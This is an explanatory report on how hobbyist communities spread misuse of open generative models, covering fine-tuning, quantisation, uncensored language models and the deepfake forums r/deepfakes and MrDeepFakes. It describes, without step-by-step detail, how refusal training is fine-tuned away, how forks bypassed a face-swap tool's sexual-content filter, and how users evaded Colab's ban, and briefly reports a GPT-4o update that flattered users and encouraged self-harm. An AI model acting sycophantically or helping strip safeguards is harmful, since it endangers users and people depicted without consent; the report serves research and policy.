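# How hobbyist online communities have advanced and spread the misuse of open generative models

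## Open-weight models and how hobbyists change them

Generative AI models produce new text, images, audio or video after training on large collections of existing material. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and offer access to them. Others publish the model as a file that anyone can download, run at home and alter. Since 2017, enthusiasts on forums, chat servers and model-sharing sites have improved generative tools, adapted them to run on cheaper computers, made them easier to install, and shared the results with one another and the public. Some of this work has served abuse, going into tools for making sexual images of real people without their consent (non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII), into child sexual abuse material, and into language models that no longer refuse requests.

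The history begins with the face-swapping programs of 2017 and continues today. It includes the image generator Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, and LLaMA, a Meta language model whose weights leaked in 2023. Few of the people involved were AI researchers. They could do much of what they did because a published model is a file of numbers, and changing those numbers takes far less money and skill than producing them.

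### What a download hands over

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training repeatedly adjusts until the model's outputs come close to what its developer wants. The software that runs a model is fairly generic, so whoever has the weights has, for practical purposes, the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. People often call such models "open source", but most are not, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), because their developers hold back the training code and data, and some, like Meta with its Llama models, attach restrictive licences. The missing code and data make little difference to someone who wants to change the model, because finished weights can be altered without them.

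With a hosted service, by contrast, the user types a request, the company's computers run the model, and only the answer comes back. The company can therefore monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, close an account, update its safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to capability, lists these controls among others. None of them works on a downloaded copy, because it runs on a machine that the user owns or rents, and the developer sees none of the activity. Some companies also let customers customise a hosted model, but the company keeps the weights and can still use these controls.

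Developers cannot take back a model file once they have published it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people have been downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main model hub (a site for sharing models). If evaluators had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have replaced the copies people had already downloaded.

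Deleting a model from a hub still keeps many casual users from finding it again, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier. Someone more determined can look for a copy that another user has kept or uploaded elsewhere.

### Fine-tuning and adapters

Developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a leading model from scratch. Hobbyists fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a new and usually much smaller set of examples, which changes its weights and behaviour. People fine-tune models for minority languages, legal drafting or medical note-taking. The same procedure can train an image generator to reproduce one person's face. A model variant is a released model that has been altered by fine-tuning or any other method.

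In its plain form, fine-tuning can change every weight, and the result is a file as large as the original. For GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights, each customised copy would take up 350 GB. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a way round this. A model's weights sit mostly in large rectangular tables, or matrices. Call one of them W. Fine-tuning replaces it with a new matrix W′, and LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation) requires the difference between the two to be the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

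W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, the adapter's rank, is small. During training, W stays fixed and only B and A change. B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and the adapted model is initially identical to the original.

A typical matrix in a language model with 8 billion weights is 4,096 by 4,096, so it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter for that matrix needs 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers for each of A and B. The total is 131,072, or about 0.8% of the original.

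This saving limits the changes an adapter can make to W. BA has a value for each of the 16.8 million entries, but each value is a sum of just 16 products, so some changes are impossible. Hu and colleagues guessed that the changes people want when they adapt a model are simple enough to fit within this limit, and their experiments supported this. In GPT-3, a rank of one or two could be enough, although the full rank is 12,288. A smaller model called RoBERTa averaged 89.0 on a standard set of language tests with an adapter and 88.9 with full fine-tuning.

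The reduction in file size matters most for the spread of model variants. In one GPT-3 set-up, the file for a customised version shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB, small enough to send to a friend. Storing one copy of the original model and a hundred adapters would take 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies. A user can add BA to W, so that the model runs as fast as it did before customisation, and later subtract it to swap in another adapter. *BaLoRA* (2026), a recent refinement of the method, still starts from the same equation.

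An adapter does nothing without the model it modifies, so people can share adapters freely only where the base weights are public. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) counted 232,164 items that users had published by January 2025 on Civitai, a hub for image models. About 94% were adapters and 4% were complete models.

### Quantisation

To run a model, a computer normally has to hold the model's weights in memory. Developers commonly publish each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so a model with 8 billion weights needs 16 GB for the weights alone. Quantisation reduces this by storing the weights at lower precision. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, the same model needs 4 GB. Phones in 2025 typically had 4 to 8 GB of memory and consumer laptops 16 to 32 GB, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). The 16-bit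 version would fill the memory of a laptop with 16 GB, while the 4-bit version would take up a quarter of it.

Four bits can distinguish only sixteen values, so software usually rounds weights in small blocks. In one common format, it takes 32 weights at a time, stores a single scale s for the block, and records each weight as a whole number q from −8 to 7. It then computes s × q when it needs the weight. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.033 is stored as 3 and comes back as 0.030.

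Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, measured how this rounding affects an 8-billion-weight Llama model from Meta. The 16-bit file was 16.1 GB. The 4-bit versions were between 4.7 and 5.1 GB, which cuts the memory needed by about 70%. They were slightly larger than a quarter of the original size because the scales take up room and some parts of the model stay at higher precision. The 4-bit versions performed almost as well as the original, averaging between 68.0 and 69.2 over five benchmarks, compared with 69.5. The loss became clear only at 3 bits, where the most compressed version averaged 65.5 and its score on mathematics problems fell from 77.6 to 68.3.

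Serving and fine-tuning the largest open models still takes serious hardware and expertise. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, has a trillion weights, which take up about 500 GB even at 4 bits each. Because of these demands, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) places the risk of misuse of the largest models mainly with well-resourced actors. Ordinary users work with much smaller models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that the median model people downloaded from Hugging Face in 2025 had 406 million weights, although the mean was about 20 billion.

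### Which safeguards survive a download

Developers place some safeguards against misuse outside a model's weights. They filter what the user types and what the model produces, monitor accounts, and ban users. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves. A developer can train a language model to refuse certain requests, or leave certain material out of the training data so that the model never acquires a particular ability.

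A company that hosts its model controls safeguards such as account bans, filters and refusal training, but anyone who downloads the weights controls them for their own copy. Account bans can't stop someone from running the model on a private computer. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues describe such filters as trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. Refusal training remains in the downloaded weights, though further fine-tuning can remove it. Enthusiasts call a language model with its refusals removed an uncensored model. A jailbreak, by contrast, is a prompt that gets a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. It leaves the weights unchanged and can work on hosted models too.

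Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this difficult. The most promising way is to leave material out of the training data, because the person altering the model must then supply what is missing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing harmful examples can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove useful abilities. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, but also one on gpt-oss in which it was ineffective. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering but to do little about simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. An uncensored model differs from its original mainly in whether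 it refuses such requests, so filtering the training data is weak protection against uncensoring.

A safeguard needs to be removed only once. Most users lack the skill or the wish to do it, but they don't have to if someone else publishes the altered weights. This doesn't settle a given release's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what existing tools already make possible.

### Four kinds of contribution

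In this report, a hobbyist is someone who works on generative models without being employed by the models' developer, and does so for their own use, out of interest, or for standing among other enthusiasts. The term does not imply good or bad intent. Some hobbyists later sell what they make, and some commit offences with it.

Hobbyists advance and spread a capability by improving a technique, packaging it, teaching it and redistributing it. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) give a harmless example of how this work divides in *Open AI in the Wild*, their study of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run language models on their own machines. One member published a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM and the method behind it, but could not train larger versions. Other members asked for them and, with nobody organising the effort, several gave computing time to train models with 7,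 13 and 30 billion weights, which they then posted in quantised form for everyone else.

Improvements can also come from outside laboratories. The quantisation formats that Kurt tested belong to llama.cpp, a community-built program for running language models on ordinary computers. Volunteers developed them largely through discussions and proposed code changes, with little formal publication. Packaging such techniques as software lets non-specialists install and use them. For image models, Wagner and Cetinic credit programs with graphical interfaces for enabling people without advanced technical skills to customise models.

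Teaching is easy to overlook because it produces no new software. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) examined 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from communities concerned with sexual AI imagery, much of it depicting real people. The paper distinguishes "tool providers", who build or distribute the means of making images, from "knowledge providers", who write tutorials, keep lists of resources and help newcomers troubleshoot. A model file is of little use to someone who can't get it to run, and people in these communities are often willing to help.

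Redistributors repackage and republish other people's model variants, and they appear to be largely separate from the people who make the variants. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) identified at least 1,055 Hugging Face accounts that produced uncensored models between January 2024 and March 2026, and at least 1,011 that redistributed them. Only 24% of the producers did both. Redistributors repackaged each original 2.4 times on average, mostly by quantising it. The copies are under other accounts, and sometimes on other sites, and they stay up when the original is taken down.

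### Legitimate work and shared tools

Most hobbyist work on open models is legitimate. The members of r/LocalLLaMA whom Lee and colleagues studied wanted privacy, reliability and room to experiment. One used a local model in therapy work to keep patients' information private. Another had seen an unannounced update to a hosted service break a working set-up. A third calculated that a large job cost $20 in electricity at home and $400 through the cheapest hosted provider. Many also disliked filters they saw as paternalistic, and used uncensored models for horror stories and erotic role-play. They tended to rate the risk of misuse as low, reasoning that bad actors will exist whether or not models are available.

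10a Labs identified 12,360 repositories on Hugging Face connected with removing safeguards, equivalent to about 0.6% of the more than two million models Longpre and colleagues counted on the site. This estimate is rough because the two counts cover different periods and a keyword search misses models with discreet names, but even a severalfold error would leave a small minority. The problem looks worse among image models. Wagner and Cetinic classed about 15% of the adapters on Civitai as imitations of particular real individuals.

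Hobbyists, sellers and offenders draw on the same stock of tools. The 4chan users studied by Medeiros and colleagues made sexual images of real people with general-purpose interfaces, models and adapters, and shared them through ordinary model hubs and file-sharing services. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have also become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Models also move in both directions between hobbyists and businesses. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned an uncensored language model from a well-known hobbyist producer and offered it to paying customers, after which volunteers on Hugging Face repackaged it 73 times.

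## Reddit's r/deepfakes and the first face-swapping tools, 2017–2020

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes". In late 2017, he posted pornographic videos in which he had replaced the performers' faces with those of actresses such as Gal Gadot. He made them on his home computer with open-source code, according to Sophos News (2018), and in the early ones Gadot's face did not track properly. That December, he told Samantha Cole of Vice that he was a programmer interested in machine learning, not a professional researcher.

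He posted first in r/CelebFakes, a Reddit forum (subreddit) whose members had for years pasted celebrities' faces onto photographs of porn performers. A dedicated subreddit, r/deepfakes, soon followed, though accounts of its start differ. According to Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018), his fans created it, but according to The Register's *FYI* (2018), he did. Timothy Anderson of Stanford University dates it to 2 November 2017. The subreddit archive used in *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) starts only on 14 December.

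On 15 December another user put a copy of his code on GitHub, a site where programmers share and jointly develop software. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, later recorded 1,006 forks of that copy, which are duplicates that other users had made to work on separately.

Users of the first face-swapping tools trained a new model for each pair of faces because there was no finished model to download. They shared code, know-how and collections of face pictures. Hobbyists were not yet altering a company's open-weight model, and developers had built in no safeguards to remove.

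### How an autoencoder swaps faces

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the picture from that list. The list is too short to record every pixel, so the encoder learns to keep whatever is most useful for rebuilding a face.

To swap the faces of two people, A and B, the software trains one encoder, E, on pictures of both. It also trains a separate decoder for each person, D_A and D_B. For any picture x_A of the first person and x_B of the second, training aims for

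D_A(E(x_A)) ≈ x_A  and  D_B(E(x_B)) ≈ x_B

Up to this point the software has only learned to reproduce pictures it already had. The swap comes at output, when it encodes a video frame showing B and gives the result to A's decoder:

D_A(E(x_B))

A's decoder was trained only to draw A, so it draws A's face. But the numbers it is given came from a picture of B, so the face has B's expression, head angle and lighting. The software does this for every frame and blends each new face into the video.

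The method depends on the shared encoder. With two separate encoders, the same numbers might represent an open mouth in A's pictures and a turned head in B's, so A's decoder would produce the wrong image. A single encoder trained on both people tends to encode similar expressions similarly, though this is not guaranteed. If the pictures of A never show her laughing, her decoder also has little basis for producing a laugh when B laughs. In the forums, Cole saw many failed attempts with blurred, twisted faces, which members had posted so that others could learn from them.

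The Reddit user swapped faces with an autoencoder. Some histories of deepfakes, including The Decoder's timeline, centre instead on generative adversarial networks, a more complex technique in which one network generates fake images and another tries to detect them. *DeepFaceLab* (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a later and much more polished program that still uses an encoder and decoders.

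### FakeApp and what the community added

Academic researchers had developed autoencoders, and companies had published the software needed to train them on a home graphics card. An early project page of FaceSwap, an open-source program that grew out of the Reddit code, credits the original user with assembling a technique that people outside academia had ignored. Other hobbyists then made the technique usable by people who could not have assembled it themselves.

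The biggest step was FakeApp, a Windows program that another Reddit user, "deepfakeapp", released in January 2018. It ran on TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, but users did not have to install the programming language Python or read any code. They still needed a suitable graphics card, hundreds or thousands of pictures of the person, and several hours for training. Its maker told The Register that it was meant to bring face-swapping to people without a technical background, and accepted that some of them would abuse it.

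The Next Web's *Redditors are still fapping to fake celebrity porn created by AI* (2018) reported that the maker also planned a version in which users would pick a video, download a network already trained on a certain face from a public library, and make the swap by pressing one button. Hobbyists eventually built public libraries of adapters that let image generators reproduce real people's faces.

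r/deepfakes had about 15,000 members on 25 January, according to The Next Web. When Reddit closed it 13 days later it had nearly 90,000 by Vice's count, or more than 91,000 according to a BBC figure that The Week's *Deepfakes* repeats. FakeApp can't take all the credit for this sixfold growth, because the press discovered the subject in the same fortnight. Stylist's *We should all celebrate the deletion of 'Deepfake' celebrity porn videos* put the program's downloads at more than 100,000, a figure it gave as reported.

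Far fewer people took part than subscribed. The archive that Timmerman and colleagues used contains about 1,500 accounts but lacks comments from the subreddit's last weeks. The true number was therefore higher, but most subscribers probably only watched.

Active members gave each other a lot of help. They asked how to make faces less blurry or how to line up the eyebrows, and Cole describes a community willing to walk newcomers through every problem. They also shared "facesets", collections of pictures of one person's face, usually taken from videos, so that other users could skip the most tedious part of the work. Timmerman and colleagues found that technical assistance was the most common type of discussion across r/deepfakes and the forum that succeeded it.

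The women in the videos had not consented to any of this. Cole noted that members discussed real people in terms of datasets and training times. A minor celebrity on YouTube told Cole that she had learned of a deepfake of herself when her middle-school-age viewers found it and asked whether it was really her.

### Reddit's ban

Reddit banned r/deepfakes on 7 February 2018. It split an existing rule into one on sexual content involving minors and another on "involuntary pornography", and announced that it would ban communities devoted to either. The chat service Discord, Twitter, Pornhub and the image host Gfycat had acted against deepfake pornography within the previous week. Some members had expected Reddit to leave them alone because the videos were hosted on other sites.

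Reddit also banned r/CelebFakes, the older forum where the first videos had appeared. It left up r/FakeApp and r/SFWdeepfakes, which prohibited pornography but allowed discussion of the tools. FakeApp's website went offline early in 2018, according to The Decoder, but the code on GitHub stayed up. Vice reported on the day of the ban that deepfake makers had already set up new Discord channels and their own websites.

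One of those websites, MrDeepFakes, opened eight days later and became the main meeting place. From the start of 2020 to August 2021, its forum averaged 724.5 posts a month. Timmerman and colleagues calculate that this was about 9.5% of r/deepfakes' activity at its peak in January 2018, which would make the peak roughly 7,600 posts.

The ban probably explains some of that fall, since people are less likely to come across a forum on a pornographic site than a subreddit. But posting peaked in the month of FakeApp's release, amid heavy press coverage, and interest would likely have dropped anyway. The figures also count posts, not videos. Experienced users with working software have less reason to post questions, so video production could have held steady even as posting fell.

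Deepfakes also remained on Reddit. Gamage, Ghasiya and colleagues (2022), in *Are Deepfakes Concerning?*, searched the site for the word and collected 6,638 posts and 86,425 comments from 2018 to 2021. Much of this was ordinary talk about politics, pornography or how realistic the videos looked, but users also helped each other make deepfakes, and some sold them as a service.

### FaceSwap and DeepFaceLab

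The volunteers who started FaceSwap were dissatisfied with the first copy of the code on GitHub, in which simple bugs had gone unfixed for days. FaceSwap's earliest project page calls it a "fan-made" version for active users. The volunteers named their GitHub account after the Reddit user and offered to hand it over if he wanted to run the project, but he apparently never did.

FaceSwap's developers later published a statement of the software's purpose. An early version included the line "Faceswap is not for creating porn", according to a copy of the FaceSwap page. A later version replaced "porn" with "inappropriate content", and both versions ruled out changing anyone's face without consent. The developers enforced this by refusing to help people who wanted to make sexual material and banning them from the project's forum and chat server.

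DeepFaceLab, first released in 2018, had no such policy. Its developers sent users for help to MrDeepFakes, a site whose main purpose was hosting non-consensual deepfake pornography. Timmerman and colleagues counted eight links to the site on the project's GitHub page. In March 2020, the developers also invited supporters on the DeepFaceLab page to collect facesets of "any celebrity" and share them with the community.

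DeepFaceLab was also a hobbyist project. Seven of the eleven people who wrote the 2020 DeepFaceLab paper gave their affiliation as "freelancer", and the others included a visual-effects artist and two researchers at a Chinese university. Petrov and colleagues called DeepFaceLab the dominant face-swapping framework, and its developers claimed on the project page that it was used to make more than 95% of deepfake videos. Nobody seems to have checked that number, but other evidence supports the claim that DeepFaceLab was dominant. Timmerman and colleagues sampled thirty deepfake tutorials on YouTube and found that 57% linked directly to DeepFaceLab or to its sister program for live video.

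### What open-source contributors thought they could control

For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed eleven people from an open-source deepfake project. They do not name the project, but its origins on Reddit, move to GitHub and public statement all match FaceSwap's. The interviewees, all men, included developers, moderators and users, and had a median of seven years' experience in programming and two in AI. The researchers also watched discussions in the project's chat room and on GitHub.

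A project leader helped recruit the interviewees, and people willing to discuss the ethics of deepfakes with an academic are unlikely to be the worst offenders. The study is good evidence of how the people running such a project reasoned, but much weaker evidence of how its users behaved.

Most interviewees thought they could do very little about misuse, first because of the project's licence. The GNU General Public License lets anyone run the software for any purpose and requires published modifications to carry the same terms. This freedom is a founding principle of the free software movement. Widder explains in Stack Overflow's *can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022) that the Free Software Foundation opposes even licence terms that would forbid torture, arguing that nobody could enforce them. Project leaders described the licence as something they had to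 accept, although one who was unhappy with it had helped to choose it.

Leaders considered adding a filter to block pornographic images, or a watermark to identify the output as fake. They decided against both because anyone can remove such features from open-source code. One leader thought a filter would do harm, because someone would publish a fork without it and users would move there, where there would be no ethical guidelines or moderators.

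The tools' developers also argued that the technology would spread with or without them. "This genie's out of the bottle," one said, and others pointed out that people could use rival programs if theirs vanished. Several compared their software to Photoshop or paint, whose makers nobody blames for an offensive picture. Some argued that more deepfakes would do good by teaching people to distrust what they see.

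Others were reassured by how hard it still was to make a convincing fake. But the project's leaders were working to make the software easier to use and its results more realistic, so they were removing whatever protection that difficulty offered.

Project leaders could still refuse to advise anyone making pornography and remove them from the channels they ran, which one leader called the best they could do. This fitted their principles, since a licence that lets people use software doesn't oblige its developers to teach them. They applied the rule broadly and could immediately ban someone just for discussing sexual content on the chat server. One leader did not object to pornography as such but did not want to work out, case by case, whether the person in it had consented.

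Even so, they knew some users broke the rule undetected. "They're not going to tell us," the same leader said of users with a forbidden purpose. Another leader sometimes learned of pornographic use from crash logs, the automatic reports developers use to find bugs. He tried not to read those details, since he wanted the logs to improve the software and did not believe he could stop people from using it anyway.

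### Whether withholding help worked

The contributors had good reason to think that withholding help would make a difference, because questions about how to get the tools working dominated the forums. *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?* (2023), a study that asked university students to make deepfakes, notes that many of the tools ran only on Windows and required a particular kind of graphics card and downloads of several gigabytes.

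But people whom FaceSwap's leaders had banned could get help from many others, including through tutorials on YouTube. Tutorials that pointed to DeepFaceLab or its sister program had 87% of the views in Timmerman and colleagues' sample, and those programs' project pages pointed users to MrDeepFakes. General programming sites offered little help. A search for DeepFaceLab on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, returned fifteen questions, only six of which had answers. The most obvious place to get help was therefore MrDeepFakes, which hosted the material FaceSwap had refused to support.

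The leaders had worried that a filter would push users towards a version with no rules, and refusing help could similarly push them towards a rival with none. Nobody has measured how many users switched to a rival or gave up after a refusal. DeepFaceLab's popularity may also have had little to do with its attitude to pornography, because the software was very good. One professional whom Widder and colleagues interviewed doubted that even Disney had anything better.

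Refusing help clearly did not prevent the abuse of FaceSwap. In the project's statement, its developers had said they were troubled that the software "can be used" for unethical things. In Packt's *A manifesto for the ethical use of deepfakes*, from a later book by FaceSwap developers, they are troubled that it "has been used" in such ways. More broadly, Widder and colleagues cite a 2019 survey which found that 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography.

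A filter might have done more to prevent misuse than the leaders acknowledged. It would have affected everyone who used the standard version, including those who never asked for help. One interviewee thought it would stop many people, since those who want this material mostly care about the result and not about how the software works. Only good programmers could remove the filter, but as with an uncensored model, just one of them could have done so and shared the result. A filter would therefore probably have delayed misuse, and the length of the delay would have depended on how easily people could find the unfiltered fork.

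Widder and colleagues distinguish between harm from faults in the code and harm from software that works as intended. Openness helps with the first kind. One interviewee recalled that the maker of a closed-source face-swapping app had hidden a program in it that used people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, which is much harder to hide when anyone can read the code. Openness doesn't help in the same way with the second kind, because publishing the code doesn't reveal what people do with it.

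GitHub and Google had more leverage over the project's leaders than the leaders had over users. Google had removed the project from its search results, and GitHub had put its page behind a login. One leader said the public statement was a response to this. He also removed pornographic images from old discussion threads and adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub had made a condition of lifting the login requirement.

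GitHub was inconsistent, however. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how GitHub left FaceSwap's code up while quickly disabling some other abusive projects. FaceSwap's leaders complained to Widder and colleagues that a rival project linked directly to a porn site for technical support and had apparently faced no such restrictions. GitHub did not act against DeepFaceLab until 2024.

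## The MrDeepFakes forum, 2018–2025

MrDeepFakes was a website for pornographic deepfakes that opened in February 2018, eight days after Reddit closed r/deepfakes, and ran until May 2025. Its front page looked like that of any free pornography site, with videos that members had uploaded. The site also had a forum where members answered technical questions, shared tools and facesets, and ordered custom videos from one another. Each of these activities had its own section, whereas r/deepfakes had mixed most of them in a single stream of posts. MrDeepFakes also gave creators ways to earn money.

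Timmerman and colleagues collected more than 5,200 of the forum's threads, from its opening to August 2021. Technical help made up 42% of the threads, and the sharing of facesets, trained models and similar materials another 20%. The biggest change since Reddit was the growth of trade. On r/deepfakes, people had offered to pay for a deepfake about seven times a month. In August 2021, MrDeepFakes members started 70 threads in the section for paid requests. Sexual material accounted for 98.5% of all requests on the forum, paid or free.

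### Members' views and their distrust of outsiders

Timmerman and colleagues read the 148 threads in the forum's general discussion section and sorted members' opinions by theme. A vocal group held that making pornography of someone without consent is wrong. Others replied that a video is not violence, that deepfakes were a young art form, or that they were only doing with video what people had long done with photographs. Some said they would be flattered to appear in a deepfake. One member claimed to be motivated by the technology and to make pornography because people wanted it. But everyone who discussed fraud or deception opposed it, partly because they feared it would bring tighter laws.

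Members often asked whether making deepfakes, or even watching them, was a crime. Most of those who discussed the future expected governments to outlaw their work eventually. A few thought a ban would change little, because the tools were open source and still had active developers.

After the bans of early 2018, members expected every other platform to ban them too. One wrote that a Discord server for deepfakes would probably be banned "even if it's SFW" (safe for work, meaning free of sexual content). In June 2021, some members found that their internet providers were blocking MrDeepFakes and worried about losing it as well. Members exchanged advice on hiding their identities, and the site's leaders urged caution with journalists. Others credited the press with bringing r/deepfakes its audience and proposed a publicity campaign. The researchers met the same wariness when they posted an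 offer to pay for interviews. More than 250 people viewed it, two replied and one gave an interview.

Timmerman and colleagues blame this partly on Reddit's decision to close a whole community at once. They argue that this removed the technical help along with the pornography, and that both then reappeared in the same place. Someone who wanted to learn face-swapping for film work now learned it on a site where nearly all the paying customers wanted sexual videos of people who had not consented.

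The distrust is well documented in the members' own words, but the argument about its cause is weaker. r/deepfakes had already combined technical help with pornography, and Reddit left up two forums where people could discuss the tools without it, so learners had somewhere else to go. The researchers also read only the posts of people who had stayed, so they can't tell how many lost interest after the ban. Better software might have enlarged the market wherever the community had settled.

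### The size of the site and its market

MrDeepFakes drew little attention in its first years and grew quickly from 2021. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024), published at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, examined the site near its height. The researchers used an automated browser to collect its public pages in October and November 2023, recording text and video details but downloading no images or videos. They found 42,986 videos, which depicted about 3,800 people and had more than 1.5 billion views in total. Among the 1,942 people who appeared most often, 95.3% were women, mostly actors, musicians and other entertainers.

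About 611,000 people had registered on the site, but only 1,880 had ever uploaded a video, and 657 of those had supplied more than 95% of the collection. The site gave 488 uploaders a "verified creator" badge, which required them to describe how they worked, show evidence of it, and have at least three videos on the site. The badge let them sell downloads, earn cryptocurrency and skip the moderators' checks. Buyers cared about reputation too. Some praised creators as artists, and in 7% of the requests that Han and colleagues read closely, the buyer presented the commission as a service to the community.

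The site's rules allowed sexual deepfakes only of celebrities, defined by their number of social media followers. Of the 1,942 people, 271 fell far below these thresholds and 29 had no online presence that the researchers could find. Two uploaders had posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters, who had little or no following. Han and colleagues note that some people may have deleted their accounts after finding themselves on the site, which would make the true number of non-celebrities smaller. But the researchers examined only the half of people who were depicted most often, and obscure people are probably more common in the other half. Moderators also left up requests for deepfakes of people the buyers knew. One buyer asked for a video of a partner and later thanked the seller for delivering it within a week from a few photos.

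The researchers counted 830 threads from people offering to pay for a video and 411 from people hoping to get one free. Those offering to pay were more likely to receive a reply (94.7% compared with 72.9%) and typically received it sooner (within 16 hours compared with five days). More than 90% of buyers made only one public request, perhaps because they then dealt with their seller in private.

The average price of a custom video was $87.50, based on only 58 posts because buyers and sellers mostly settled prices in private messages. Prices ranged from $1 for a one-minute clip to $1,500, but the top figure was a moderator's estimate of what a film-effects professional would charge for a scene the moderator thought AI could not produce. Moderators told buyers to distrust anything under $50, though at least one of them sold videos and stood to gain from higher prices.

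The study covers only public, English-language activity, so it misses private deals and the Russian and French parts of the forum. By the time the researchers opened the video pages, 1,948 were also inaccessible, and most of the deleted ones carried a notice that the creator had requested removal. The totals are therefore probably too low.

### Troubleshooting, code and academic papers

Half of all threads in the sections on sexual deepfake videos were about troubleshooting. Of the 3,256 question threads Han and colleagues examined, 80.6% got a reply, with a median wait of 3.4 hours. About the same share of questions on Stack Overflow got an answer, with a median wait of 40 minutes, but that site had 26 million members. People who had joined within the previous 45 days started 39.3% of the question threads. The main guide to DeepFaceLab had two million views.

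Newcomers could apparently get help from the people who wrote DeepFaceLab. Its maintainer seems to have had a forum account with a "developer" badge, and several people who co-wrote the 2020 paper about the program also seem to have been active there, some as staff or administrators. The version of the paper published in a journal in 2023 covers possible abuse in more detail than the first but still does not directly address sexual deepfakes.

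FaceSwap's leaders refused to help anyone making pornography. Some MrDeepFakes members cited that refusal as a reason for preferring DeepFaceLab, which they also said handled partly covered faces better. Han and colleagues conclude that withholding technical support is not a viable way to prevent abuse. That seems right as long as a forum like MrDeepFakes exists, since anyone FaceSwap turned away could get an answer there the same day.

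The forum also connected hobbyists with academic research. Members posted 936 links to 141 GitHub repositories. Sixty of the repositories were tied to 43 academic papers, including 13 from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Six of the papers came out in 2023, the year of the crawl. The oldest, from 2001, described a way to match the colours of two images, which helps to blend a face into a video.

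These links show that members followed the research closely, but not how many people got the code to work or whether it improved the videos. Han and colleagues did not measure quality over time. Most of the ideas came from university researchers who had published their code. Forum members found the code, tried it on the problems they cared about and told each other which parts were useful.

Some programmers went further and altered the tools. Roop, a face-swapping program that its developers have since abandoned, included a filter to block sexual output. The forum linked to nine forks of Roop, seven of which bypassed the filter. Members also found ways around the safeguards in three of nine similar tools that their developers described as safe for work. The numbers are small, but they fit what FaceSwap's leaders predicted when they decided not to add a filter to their own program.

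### Scarce pictures, skill and hardware

Even with this help, making a convincing deepfake was hard work. Moderators called good face pictures the most important ingredient and advised collecting thousands, with varied angles and expressions. Members readily gave away the collections, or facesets, they already had. Han and colleagues found 711 threads about sharing them, of which only two offered or asked for money. New facesets were harder to get. Of 326 threads asking for a faceset of a new person, 39.6% got a reply and only 8% got a link to a file-sharing site.

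The shortage of pictures affected prices. Buyers expected to pay more for a video of a man because most facesets on the forum were of women. Sellers sometimes charged less if the customer supplied the pictures. People therefore had some protection if few pictures of them existed.

Seventeen of the 141 repositories held newer tools designed to work with little data, and some of their developers claimed that a single photo was enough. Forum members disagreed about how well these tools worked. They could do well on simple videos but struggled when a face turned sideways or something passed in front of it. The company behind one commercial program admitted in a thread that this was a big challenge "for all deepfake methods". People who wanted something quick and cheap could use the new tools themselves, but those who wanted a difficult scene still had to find and pay an expert.

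The software was free but complicated, judging by the amount of troubleshooting on the forum. The hardware cost money, and some members could not obtain it. One could not afford to import a graphics card, and another worried about the electricity bill.

Many members turned to Google Colab, which lets people run programs on Google's computers through a web browser and has a free tier. It was by far the most popular service of its kind on the forum, with 92 links compared with 26 for the next. One member wrote in 2019 that it did in an hour what had taken a home computer a day.

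### Google's ban on training deepfakes and GitHub's action against DeepFaceLab

In May 2022, Google banned the training of deepfakes on Colab. Within a month, members of MrDeepFakes were reporting that Colab kept cutting off their sessions, and some said they knew of no other free option. Others quickly posted workarounds, at least one of which required no programming knowledge. Google and the members then adapted to each other's methods, and some members moved the discussion to private messages to avoid alerting Google. The subject came up less often by July 2024, when some users could still get Colab to work and others saw only errors.

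Members who gave up on Colab could buy a graphics card or rent computing power elsewhere, but the forum had less advice on these alternatives. When someone asked about one of them, a moderator said they had never used it and suggested looking for tutorials on YouTube.

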